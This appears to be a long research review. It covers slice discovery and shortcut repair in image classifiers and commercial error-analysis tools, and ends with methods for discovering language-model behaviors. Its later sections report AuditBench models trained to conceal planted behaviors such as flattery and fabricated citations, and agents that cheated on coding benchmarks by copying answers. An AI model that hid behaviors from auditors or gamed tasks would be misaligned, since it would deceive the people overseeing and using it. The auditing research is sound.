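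Standard training reached 79.7% on CelebA in this comparison, far above the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues reported, so a weak baseline may explain much of JTT's original advantage there. Some of JTT's benefit also seems to come from balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, its list of mistakes included many images of water birds on water. The shortcut gives the right answer for these images, but the model misclassified them because water birds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the list, worst-group accuracy fell by six points.

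All the figures so far from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues depend on group labels in the validation set. Without those labels, the averages fell to 63.1% for balanced classes, 57.9% for standard training and 54.4% for JTT. JTT therefore did worse than standard training when group labels were missing, as they would be after an unknown failure.

Simple methods are also competitive when the true groups are available for training. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave an average of 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, and group DRO took about seven times as long to train.

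*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), a repair that takes even less computation. DFR assumes that the network has already learned to represent both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight. It therefore retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) adapted DFR and JTT to models of bank and census records, and DFR did better there too.

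Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. DFR also cannot work if the network never learned the right features.

If a small balanced set is enough to repair the classifier, a developer may not need an algorithm to assign every training example to a group. Slice discovery would be more useful for naming the attribute, so that someone could label a few hundred examples by hand.

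### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

Most of these benchmarks contain one known shortcut, while real images often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to test classifiers on images with two shortcuts. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the type of car in 95% of them.

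The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost when the background, the object or both did not match the car:

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
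| EIIL, two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Every method except group DRO with both sets of labels reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. For JTT and EIIL, which shortcut got worse depended on whether the standard classifier was trained for one epoch or two. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so its mistakes mostly reflected the background shortcut. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

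The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that many classifiers treat a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by 25.4 points and JTT's by 26.4. The difference is small, although the researchers retrained only the last layer in this test.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simplified linear model. The classifier adds up the evidence from the real feature and from each shortcut it still uses, and it answers correctly if the total is positive:

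total = real feature + shortcuts that point to the right answer − shortcuts that point to the wrong answer.

Suppose the car has a strength of 1, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2. For a city car on a country road beside a fire hydrant, the total is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is correct. If a developer stops the classifier from using the object, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier gets the image wrong because the hydrant no longer compensates for the misleading background. When both shortcuts mislead, removing the object shortcut raises the total from −3 to −1. In this model, removing a shortcut can hurt some groups but never makes the worst one worse. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since every method in the table improved accuracy when both shortcuts misled.

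Alavi found the same pattern with bird photographs that had both background and watermark shortcuts. Removing the classifier's reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Shortcuts also seem to compete during training. In *MiMu* (2025), a model trained on images with both shortcuts relied less on the background than one trained with the background shortcut alone.

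A developer who repairs one discovered slice should therefore measure accuracy on the other groups again, including groups that had seemed fine.

### Comparisons in 2026

Alavi also compared older and newer methods using the same type of network and the same optimizer. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
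| ShortcutProbe (2025) | No | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| JTT | Yes | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | Yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

JTT beat standard training on CelebA by five points, down from 34 in the original experiments. Alavi kept the last version of the model from each training run, which may have hurt JTT because it is very sensitive to when training stops. DFR beat group DRO on all three datasets.

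ShortcutProbe did very well for a method without group labels, but it did no better than standard training on Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds. It scored 55.1% and 32.7% on the benchmark's two versions, and standard training scored 55.1% and 34.1%. The theorem from Lin and colleagues gives reason to expect such a result, because a method that works without outside information must rely on an assumption that some datasets violate.

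Alavi's own method, PEEL, gets its outside information by editing images. One version begins much like a slice discovery method:

1. For each class, it compares images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong with training images that it classifies correctly and very confidently.
2. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "the background matters".
3. An image editor changes that part of the context and leaves the object alone, and another model checks the edits.
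4. PEEL keeps a hypothesis if the edits change the classifier's scores more than irrelevant edits do.
5. It retrains the classifier on edited images so that the context no longer predicts the label.

When PEEL used the benchmarks' own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, it reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than any method with group labels. But those tools already included the right edits, so PEEL only had to select them. With an automatic image editor, it reached 80.0% and 72.0%. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check changed the type of background.

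Bad edits can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the experiment with two shortcuts, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the edits covered only the background.

### Retraining gains as evidence about slices

Improvement from retraining is an unreliable measure of a slice discovery method because it depends on much besides the groups the method finds. On skin lesion images, GEORGE's clusters separated images with and without colored patches almost perfectly, but retraining with them did not help because even the true groups could not. On Waterbirds, four-fifths of the images in the cluster that best matched the weakest group did not belong to that group, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points.

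PEEL showed an even clearer mismatch between finding a shortcut and fixing it on CelebA. It correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but the classifier retrained with automatic edits reached only 42.8% on the worst group, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

Retraining a classifier is a better test of inferred groups when only the groups change. On CelebA, changing only GEORGE's embedding produced a far purer cluster of blond men and raised worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%. Better groups can therefore make a large difference when a failure is fixable. A gain of a few points is weaker evidence that a method found meaningful groups, since balancing the classes can produce a similar gain without any group discovery.

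All these comparisons also depend on knowing the true groups in the test set. A developer who lacks them can measure only accuracy on the discovered clusters, which can overstate accuracy on the true worst group or understate how much retraining improved it. On CelebA, retraining with GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst cluster from 56.7% to 70.8%. Accuracy on the true worst group rose by about as much, but only to 53.7%. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst cluster rose by only 1.5 points, from 76.8% to 78.3%, while accuracy on the true worst group rose by 13 points.

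## Slice discovery in industrial error analysis tools

Most of the tools companies have built for finding where a classifier fails either search recorded attributes or leave the choice of slices to the user. Tools for images use embeddings, but mainly to draw maps and retrieve similar pictures, so a person still has to notice the slice.

### Slices that the user defines

TensorFlow Model Analysis (TFMA) is Google's library for evaluating models on chosen groups. In an example from TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, the user names a column, such as fur color, and TFMA evaluates the model on each group in that column. If the user names two columns, such as fur color and height, TFMA evaluates the model on combinations of the two. Fairness Indicators, a set of tools that works with TFMA, compares each group with a baseline or with another model. It can calculate confidence intervals, although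 TensorFlow's sample configuration turns them off.

The commercial platform DataRobot lets users build slices from filters. For a hospital model, a user might compare patients who stayed at least a week with those who stayed a day or two, then add a filter for preexisting conditions. FiftyOne, a tool for image and video datasets, offers similar comparisons between subsets that it calls scenarios. The example in Voxel51's *Evaluating Models* uses sunny, cloudy and rainy images, but its sample code assigns those tags at random, so any difference in accuracy between them would be chance.

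When the user defines slices in advance, without looking at the model's errors, an ordinary test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy on each one. But, as with experts' lists of subclasses, the user has to suspect the problem first.

### Decision trees and searches over attributes

Microsoft's Error Analysis, part of its Responsible AI dashboard, proposes slices automatically. It fits a decision tree that uses the input features to separate a model's errors from its correct predictions. Barlow uses the same idea with visual features from a neural network, while Error Analysis uses the columns of a table. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, each node of the tree displays three quantities:

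- the error rate, shown by how dark the red color is;
- the error coverage, or share of all errors that fall in the node, shown by how full the node is;
- the number of examples, shown by the thickness of the line leading to the node.

In the example of 10,000 images, the slice with 400 images and 200 of the 498 errors would have an error rate of 50% and error coverage of 40%. SliceLine combines severity and size into a single score, but this display lets the user weigh them separately. A second view shows error rates on a grid of one or two features the user picks. Users can also define groups, called cohorts, and investigate why the model does worse on some of them. A Microsoft tutorial does this with a model that predicts hospital readmissions.

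Text has no such columns, so Microsoft's version for text first extracts properties to use in their place. *Responsible AI text dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio (preview)* describes a tree trained on these properties and any metadata the user adds.

WeakSpot, a function of the Python toolbox PiML, also fits a tree to the model's errors. According to SelfExplainML's *WeakSpot*, the tree has at most three levels, and each group must contain a minimum number of examples.

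#### IBM's FreaAI

FreaAI, a tool from IBM, uses decision trees and ranges of numeric values to look for weak slices. IBM Research's *Managing the risk in AI* reports that the company added it to IGNITE, a testing platform for IBM's clients. In IBM's hypothetical example, a bank learns that its loan model makes too many mistakes on people aged 45 to 60 who live on the East Coast. The bank could stop making automatic decisions for that group or train a separate model for it. Stopping automatic decisions protects customers even if nobody knows why the model fails.

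FreaAI needs structured data, but *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) suggests extracting simple attributes from unstructured data, such as an image's contrast or the number of dictionary words in a text. These attributes are easy to compute but would rarely capture something like a chest drain in an X-ray.

The same paper warns that FreaAI may return several thousand slices. Each must have a *p*-value below 0.01, but FreaAI finds and tests its slices on the same data and, unlike Slice Finder, doesn't correct for the number of tests.

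#### Google's AutoSlicer

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) adapted Slice Finder's search over combinations of attributes to production systems, where a company may train a new model every day. It can look for slices where a model does worse than it does overall, or where a new model does worse than the previous one. Unlike Slice Finder and SliceLine, it also works with scores such as AUC that are not averages over individual examples.

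AutoSlicer recalculates each difference on many random resamples of the data to estimate how much it could vary by chance. It then adds conditions to the slices, starting with those that came closest to statistical significance. On census data, an exhaustive search examined 63,861 candidate slices in about 114 hours of processor time and found 303 significant ones. The prioritized search examined 30,308 in about 14 hours and found 374. The number of significant slices varies between runs because the resampling is random.

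The experiments ran on an internal cluster and measured computing costs and the number of slices found. They did not test whether engineers could use several hundred slices to improve a model.

### From a table of predictions to a reported slice

Deepchecks, an Israeli company founded in 2019, makes an open-source library for testing models and data. Its weak-segment check shows how such a tool gets from individual predictions to a slice. Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance* applies the check to a model trained on records from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans. Four invented loans are enough to show the calculation:

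| Interest rate | Probability given to the true outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 17% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 21% | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The check has four steps:

1. It calculates the loss on each example. For a classifier this is the log loss, which is −ln *p* if the model gave the true outcome a probability of *p*.
2. It selects the features that matter most to the model's predictions, unless the user chooses the features.
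3. It trains many small trees to predict the loss, each using two of the features. On the four loans, a tree that minimizes squared error would first split the interest rate between 12% and 17%, where the loss jumps.
4. It turns every final group of every tree into a segment, measures the model's performance on each one, and reports the weakest that meet a minimum size. A heatmap also shows performance in the surrounding regions.

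These were the three weakest segments in the real data:

| Segment | Share of loans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate above 16.3% | 32.7% | 62.9% |
| No mortgage account and a loan above $9,625 | 24.9% | 65.7% |
| At most one mortgage account and an installment above $325 | 33.2% | 66.1% |

At least one loan appears in all three segments, so they may not be separate problems. The result also does not explain why accuracy is low. Lenders charge riskier borrowers higher rates, so the outcomes of high-interest loans may be harder to predict.

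A model can still perform well on the weakest segments that Deepchecks reports. In an older Deepchecks example, a model that detects phishing websites has F1 scores from 0.959 to 0.970 on the six reported segments. Users who want warnings only about serious problems can set a condition that fails if performance on the weakest segment is too far below average.

Like Barlow and SEAL, the check finds and scores its groups on the same data, so some groups will look worse than they are. This matters little for a segment that covers a third of a large dataset, but much more for the smallest phishing segments, which cover about 3% of the data. A user could hold out some loans and test the rule "interest rate above 16.3%" on them, since a written rule is easy to apply to new examples.

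Limiting each tree to two features keeps the results readable but hides narrower failures, such as the four-condition group that DivExplorer found in the COMPAS data.

### Embeddings for browsing and clustering

For images, FiftyOne can reduce embeddings to a map. Voxel51's *FiftyOne Brain* presents the map as a way for users to find clusters and identify a model's most serious failures. This resembles PlaneSpot without the automatic clustering. In PlaneSpot, that step often merged groups that a person could tell apart on the map.

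Renumics, a German software company, offers a similar viewer called Spotlight, which is unrelated to the search method of the same name by d'Eon and colleagues. Users can explore images, audio, text and other data alongside embeddings, predictions and measures of uncertainty.

Renumics also developed Sliceguard, which proposes slices automatically. It groups examples by hierarchical clustering, which merges smaller clusters into larger ones, and it can cluster embeddings directly. It then ranks the clusters with methods from fairness research and looks for attributes that describe them.

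Suwelack's *Finding data slices in unstructured data* tests Sliceguard, SliceLine and WisePizza on CIFAR-100. The payments company Wise developed WisePizza for analyzing business data. The attributes included each image's label and automatic measures of darkness, brightness and blur. SliceLine selected images of maple, willow and oak trees with particular darkness scores, but Suwelack had to look at the images to see that the difficult ones showed trees against bright backgrounds. Sliceguard also found problems in the tree classes, as well as in the mouse class.

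This demonstration had no planted slices and no test on new images. Suwelack allowed SliceLine to return slices with as few as five images, which makes chance findings more likely. He also cautioned that CIFAR-100 was too simple for comparing the tools.

### Which ideas tool makers adopted

These tools fall into five groups by how a slice arises. FiftyOne appears twice because it supports two ways of working.

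| How a slice arises | Tools |
|---|---|
| The user names columns, filters or subsets | TFMA, DataRobot, FiftyOne |
| Fixed rules tag each example | Azimuth |
| An algorithm searches recorded or extracted attributes | Error Analysis, WeakSpot, FreaAI, AutoSlicer, Deepchecks |
| The user spots a cluster on a map of embeddings | FiftyOne, Renumics Spotlight |
| An algorithm clusters embeddings | Sliceguard |

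These tools use attribute filters and trees more often than automatic discovery in embeddings, and none uses a mixture model such as Domino's. SliceLine, by contrast, has moved from research into a software package maintained by the security company DataDome.

The comparison partly reflects the kind of data each tool handles. Bank and hospital records already have columns to search, so tools for them have little need for embeddings. Tools for images and text are more evenly split. FiftyOne, Renumics Spotlight and Sliceguard use embeddings, while Microsoft's text dashboard, FreaAI and the text version of Deepchecks rely on extracted attributes. A bug report on GitHub shows that Deepchecks has a check for segments defined by properties of the text. The count of tools also doesn't measure how many people use each one.

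#### Reasons for preferring attributes

Tool developers prefer interpretable slices mainly because people can act on a slice they understand. Polyzotis, Whang and colleagues (2019) chose them over clusters for *Slice Finder* because arbitrary groups of examples are harder to act on. Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) also tried clustering in *FreaAI*. It found groups on which the model did badly but could not usefully identify the features responsible. A bank can send applications from people aged 45 to 60 to a human reviewer, but it could not easily write such a policy for an unnamed region of an embedding space.

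The second reason is that results take work to check. Suwelack argues that people must verify every automatic finding, and that building tools to do this efficiently is a bottleneck. Suwelack also thinks automatic methods work best on datasets with rich metadata, which real projects often have and public benchmarks usually lack. Researchers who test their methods only on benchmarks may therefore underestimate how much a search over metadata can find.

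Many teams may not use a dedicated tool. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues, who developed Azimuth at ServiceNow, say that practitioners often rush or skip error analysis, and that they do it with a mixture of custom scripts, spreadsheets and notebooks, guided by intuition. Their interviews with practitioners led them to redesign Azimuth to avoid "choice paralysis", which a tool that returned thousands of slices would make worse.

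These reasons come from people who build such tools, so they are better evidence of why the tools are designed as they are than of what works. The studies of Barlow and VISLIX involved practitioners, but neither tested whether the tool led to a better model. To show a benefit, a study would need to compare models from teams that used a tool with models from similar teams that did not, testing both on new data.

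### Maintenance and new products in 2026

Voxel51 continues to develop FiftyOne, and its release notes list improvements such as better tools for annotating 3D scenes. The company now aims its search product at robotics and self-driving vehicles. It advertises an agent that can search for objects, scenes or failure modes from a description in ordinary language, so the user still has to suggest what to look for.

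Renumics' Spotlight was still available in May 2026. Its installation instructions covered recent versions of other software, but the same page still advertised an event from 2023.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, the open-source project that includes Error Analysis, has been less active. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, a listing from December 2025, dates the last code change to February 7, 2025. This suggests that development had slowed, but not that Microsoft has withdrawn the dashboard from its cloud service.

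Deepchecks has moved most clearly toward language models. It now sells a separate product for evaluating them, and its *0.44.0 Release Notes* describe an option to use open-weight GPT models to assess properties of the outputs. In May 2026 the security company Check Point agreed to buy Deepchecks' team and technology. Industry sources put the price at $10 million to $20 million, according to CTech's *Check Point acquires Israeli AI startup Deepchecks’ team and technology* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Check Point Acquires Deepchecks as It Builds Out Agentic Security Platform* (2026) reports that Check Point wants to use the technology to help determine whether AI agents behave reliably before and after deployment.

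Deepchecks has promised to keep its older library open source, but in November 2026, Enterprise DNA's *Deepchecks* recorded no code changes for 320 days and no new release since December 2024. Developers can still run the weak-segment check, but the median wait for a first reply to a reported problem was about 111 days.

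## What the record predicts for discovering language-model behaviors

Language models write code, answer questions and operate other software, and they sometimes do things that their developers never intended. Behavior discovery is the search for such patterns in a model's outputs without a list of what to look for. It shares many parts with slice discovery, including embeddings, clustering and automatic descriptions. If the two tasks are similar enough, the results on classifiers lead to five predictions:

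1. Methods will find a smaller share of behaviors in real models than in toy tests, because they found far fewer planted slices in photographs than in generated shapes.
2. Methods will miss or merge behaviors that are rare, narrow or present alongside others, as they did with planted slices.
3. A tidy cluster will often not be a true finding, because people's hypotheses about coherent slices were often wrong.
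4. The representation will limit what a method can find, because changing the embedding changed which slices the clusters matched.
5. Settings will be hard to choose without known answers, because small changes in settings greatly affected how many planted slices the methods found.

### Where the comparison could break down

A classifier's errors are easy to identify because every test example has a correct label. Most language-model output has no such label, so researchers must use a substitute, such as another model's judgment, people's votes or a comparison between two models. If the substitute is unreliable, a method may find patterns in the substitute's mistakes instead of the language model's.

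The behavior may also be missing from the data. X-rays without chest drains were already in the test set when a radiologist noticed the problem, but a language model may misbehave only in a situation that nobody has sampled. Even if the situation is common, the behavior may be rare. If it appears in a share *p* of responses, the chance that *n* random responses contain no example of it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

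If a behavior appears once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Clustering needs several examples to form a group.

Two other differences should make behavior discovery easier. Researchers can write new inputs, so they can test a hypothesis on fresh responses instead of searching a fixed test set for matching examples. Today's models can also read a whole transcript, propose an explanation and test it themselves.

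Comparing models is a promising substitute for labels because models differ in consistent ways. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 345,667 transcripts from 21 benchmarks of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. It found that the agents' behavior had a stable structure that depended on the model, even after controlling for the task and the software around the model.

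### Comparing two models word by word

BehaviorBox, a method that Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) introduced in *BehaviorBox*, carries slice discovery over to language models in this way. It looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another:

1. For each word in a collection of about 80 million words, a separate language model called Longformer produces an embedding of 768 numbers that reflects the word's context.
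2. BehaviorBox adds two more numbers, the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to that word. It scales them up to 70% of the list's total magnitude so that the embedding does not drown them out.
3. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each list from a few active features. There are 3,000 features, and about 50 are active for an average word.
4. For each feature, it takes up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the feature if the median difference between the two probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's.
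5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words have in common and checks the description in a second pass. The researchers then correct or discard bad descriptions by hand.

A word can have several features at once, whereas most clustering methods put each example in a single group.

Tjuatja and Neubig used BehaviorBox to compare models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model predicted text better overall than its chat version, with a perplexity of 9.9 compared with 13.9 (lower is better). But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that BehaviorBox found, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost identical perplexity but the largest number of distinguishing features, many of which involved tabs, spaces and quotation marks.

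A model that predicts existing text better may not write differently, so the researchers also had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write freely. They chose eight strings from the features, such as tabs and "https", and predicted which model would use each one more. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight predictions were statistically significant. One of the other two concerned "morrow", as in "to-morrow", which appeared in none of those texts. In a larger set of 5,000, Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did.

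BehaviorBox can therefore find real differences that nobody listed in advance, although most of them involve formatting and style. The researchers judged the features mainly by inspection, so there is no estimate of how many differences the method missed.

### Recall on planted and real behaviors

Recall is no easier to measure on a real language model than on a real classifier, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *EvalTree*. Their method has a language model describe the skill that each benchmark question requires, then embeds the descriptions and repeatedly splits them with k-means to build a tree from broad skills to narrow ones. It reports a branch if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both on the branch and on each of its large enough sub-branches. On the MATH benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and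 arrangements but only 49.1% of questions that used trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

To test coverage, Zeng and colleagues simulated benchmark results with ten planted weaknesses. EvalTree matched these weaknesses better than two earlier methods at most list lengths. Clio is a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 synthetic chats, which, unlike real conversations, came with a list of topics. It reconstructed the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

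*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its behaviors are in working models that have learned to hide them. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

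With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which has a helper model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Training | Average success across tools |
|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior, then examples of not confessing | 51.3% |
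| Conversations showing the behavior, then a method that also penalized confessions | 22.2% |

On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a similar auditing game played by people, in which three of four teams found the planted objective.

The closest thing to a recall test on natural failures uses experts' annotations. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built a system called AutoTraceGT, in which language models read agent transcripts, label what happens at each step and group the labels into categories. They compared these categories with failure types that experts had identified in the same transcripts:

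| Task | Experts' failure types that AutoTraceGT covered | AutoTraceGT categories that matched an expert type | Individual expert explanations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| General assistant questions (GAIA) | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| Simulated shopping (WebShop) | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

The first column can't be a simple count of the listed types, because 90.9% of WebShop's ten types is not a whole number. Some of the categories that matched no expert type seem real, such as agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out.

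Recall has fallen as predicted in planted tests so far, with much lower success on AuditBench when the training made behaviors harder to uncover. Nobody has properly tested whether recall is also lower for natural behaviors than for planted ones. AutoTraceGT's coverage is far above the 48% that PlaneSpot reached on photographs, which suggests reading transcripts may work better than clustering embeddings. But the experts' lists were probably incomplete, and they covered failures at defined tasks, which are easier to recognize than behaviors like a subtle political bias.

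### Rare, narrow and simultaneous behaviors

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations. Other methods have similar limits. AutoTraceGT stops when consecutive rounds of transcripts add few new categories, which may happen before a rare behavior appears. It also merges a new category into an existing one whenever they seem compatible. *TraceDance* (2026) uses Clio's approach, dividing 20,000 agent sessions into 20 clusters by domain and, separately, 20 by type of task. Clusters average 1,000 sessions, so a behavior that appeared in ten sessions would not show up. These limits support the prediction about rare behaviors, although they follow from how the systems work, not from experiments that varied a behavior's frequency.

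The evidence on narrow behaviors is mixed. In AuditBench, the investigator used ordinary chat to find a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely found a behavior that appeared only with researchers from Anthropic, to whom the model gave nothing but positive feedback. With a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found this second behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that.

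The right tool can therefore expose a narrow behavior, but this clue came from the training data the researchers used to plant it. A behavior that arose gradually during ordinary training might leave no such clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may make their models unusually easy to audit.

Natural errors in current models can be narrower still. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. Most errors therefore fell into one broad category, but knowing the category does little to identify which images cause errors. The share also depends on how the questions were selected, since the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed during development.

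The questions came in families of four close variants, and a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon passed every attempt in 80.5% of families, compared with the roughly 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants had been independent. A method that sorted these questions by task would often group one failure with three successes.

Yet the failures were systematic. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so something specific to that question must have made it difficult. The judge identified partly hidden or overlapping objects as a cause in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. This cause appeared across tasks such as counting and reading, so the best way to group failures may differ from the obvious way to group the questions.

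No one has yet tested whether each behavior is harder to find when a model has several. Every AuditBench model has only one planted behavior. EvalTree simulated ten weaknesses but did not compare this with simulations that had fewer.

### Clear descriptions of things that are not there

As predicted, tidy clusters can mislead. Zeng and colleagues found a clear example when they ran EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4's low ranking therefore reflected voters' preferences rather than a weakness in the model.

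One BehaviorBox feature, described as "landscape features and human interactions with natural and cultivated environments", supposedly favors the larger Llama model. After the researchers removed words that did not fit the description, the median difference in probability was 0.003, far below the method's threshold. In another comparison, four of the five features that favored the smaller OLMo model described the same references to illustrations in HTML files. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of differences, as Chen and colleagues found for error slices in images.

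Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts for behaviors they had not planted. They could reproduce only one of the behaviors it flagged. The others appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses, and the researchers suspect they were flukes. Some could have been real but rare, and telling the difference would take many more responses.

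Being able to generate new responses is a major advantage when testing hypotheses about language models. Johnson and colleagues could not check some hypotheses about images because too few test images matched them. Tjuatja and Neubig confirmed six of their eight predictions by having a language model generate more text.

Some descriptions also help improve models. Zeng and colleagues generated training questions about the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and these raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as general mathematics questions did. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, looked for errors where an agent's results, or a judge model's verdicts on them, varied between repeated runs. They grouped these errors and built the suggested fixes into the agent, which raised its scores on their own metrics by 8–10% at best and typically by less.

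### What the representation leaves out

Hodoscope, a tool from Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, gives the most direct evidence on representations. It compares groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same benchmark, and directs a person to actions that are unusually common in one group:

1. It divides each transcript into single actions.
2. A language model summarizes the purpose of each action and leaves out details of the particular task.
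3. Hodoscope embeds the summaries and draws them on a two-dimensional map.
4. At each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of actions in the other groups from the density in the chosen group.
5. It suggests actions for review, favoring places where the difference is large and that are far from actions it has already suggested.

The researchers tested it on three sets of coding tasks in which some agents had cheated, for example by copying the answer from files that should not have been available. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case:

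| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Clustering instead of density differences | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Without the summaries, the method did no better than random order on SWE-bench. Raw text tends to group actions by software project, while the summaries group them by purpose. Using weaker models made little difference, so the information in the representation mattered more here than the quality of the embedding model, as predicted.

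These figures are for a reviewer who already knows which group contains the cheating. The method also depends on groups behaving differently. If every model cheated equally often in the same way, the densities would cancel out and the map would show nothing unusual.

Clio's main analysis has a different blind spot because it groups conversations by what the user asked for. If a model flattered users in every kind of conversation, the flattery would not form its own cluster. An analyst could have Clio group conversations by another attribute, but would first have to think of a suitable one.

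Having a language model read transcripts avoids some of these problems, but it makes the search depend on what the model flags as noteworthy. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the cheating actions from SWE-bench, it rated the action as routine. It identified the problem only after reading a report that described it. Reading and testing are also separate skills. In AuditBench, one planted behavior made the target's responses increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Investigators received summaries that described this directly but misread it as a tendency to agree with the user.

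### Choosing settings without known answers

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models whose hidden behaviors they already knew. One tool, which adjusts the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, still lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Settings that worked on one kind of target did not carry over to others. Tools that examine the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models whose training penalized confessions.

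In one case the researchers highlight, a tool based on sparse autoencoders helped the investigator detect a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. That model was among the 12 used for tuning, so the result probably overstates how well the tool would work on an unfamiliar behavior.

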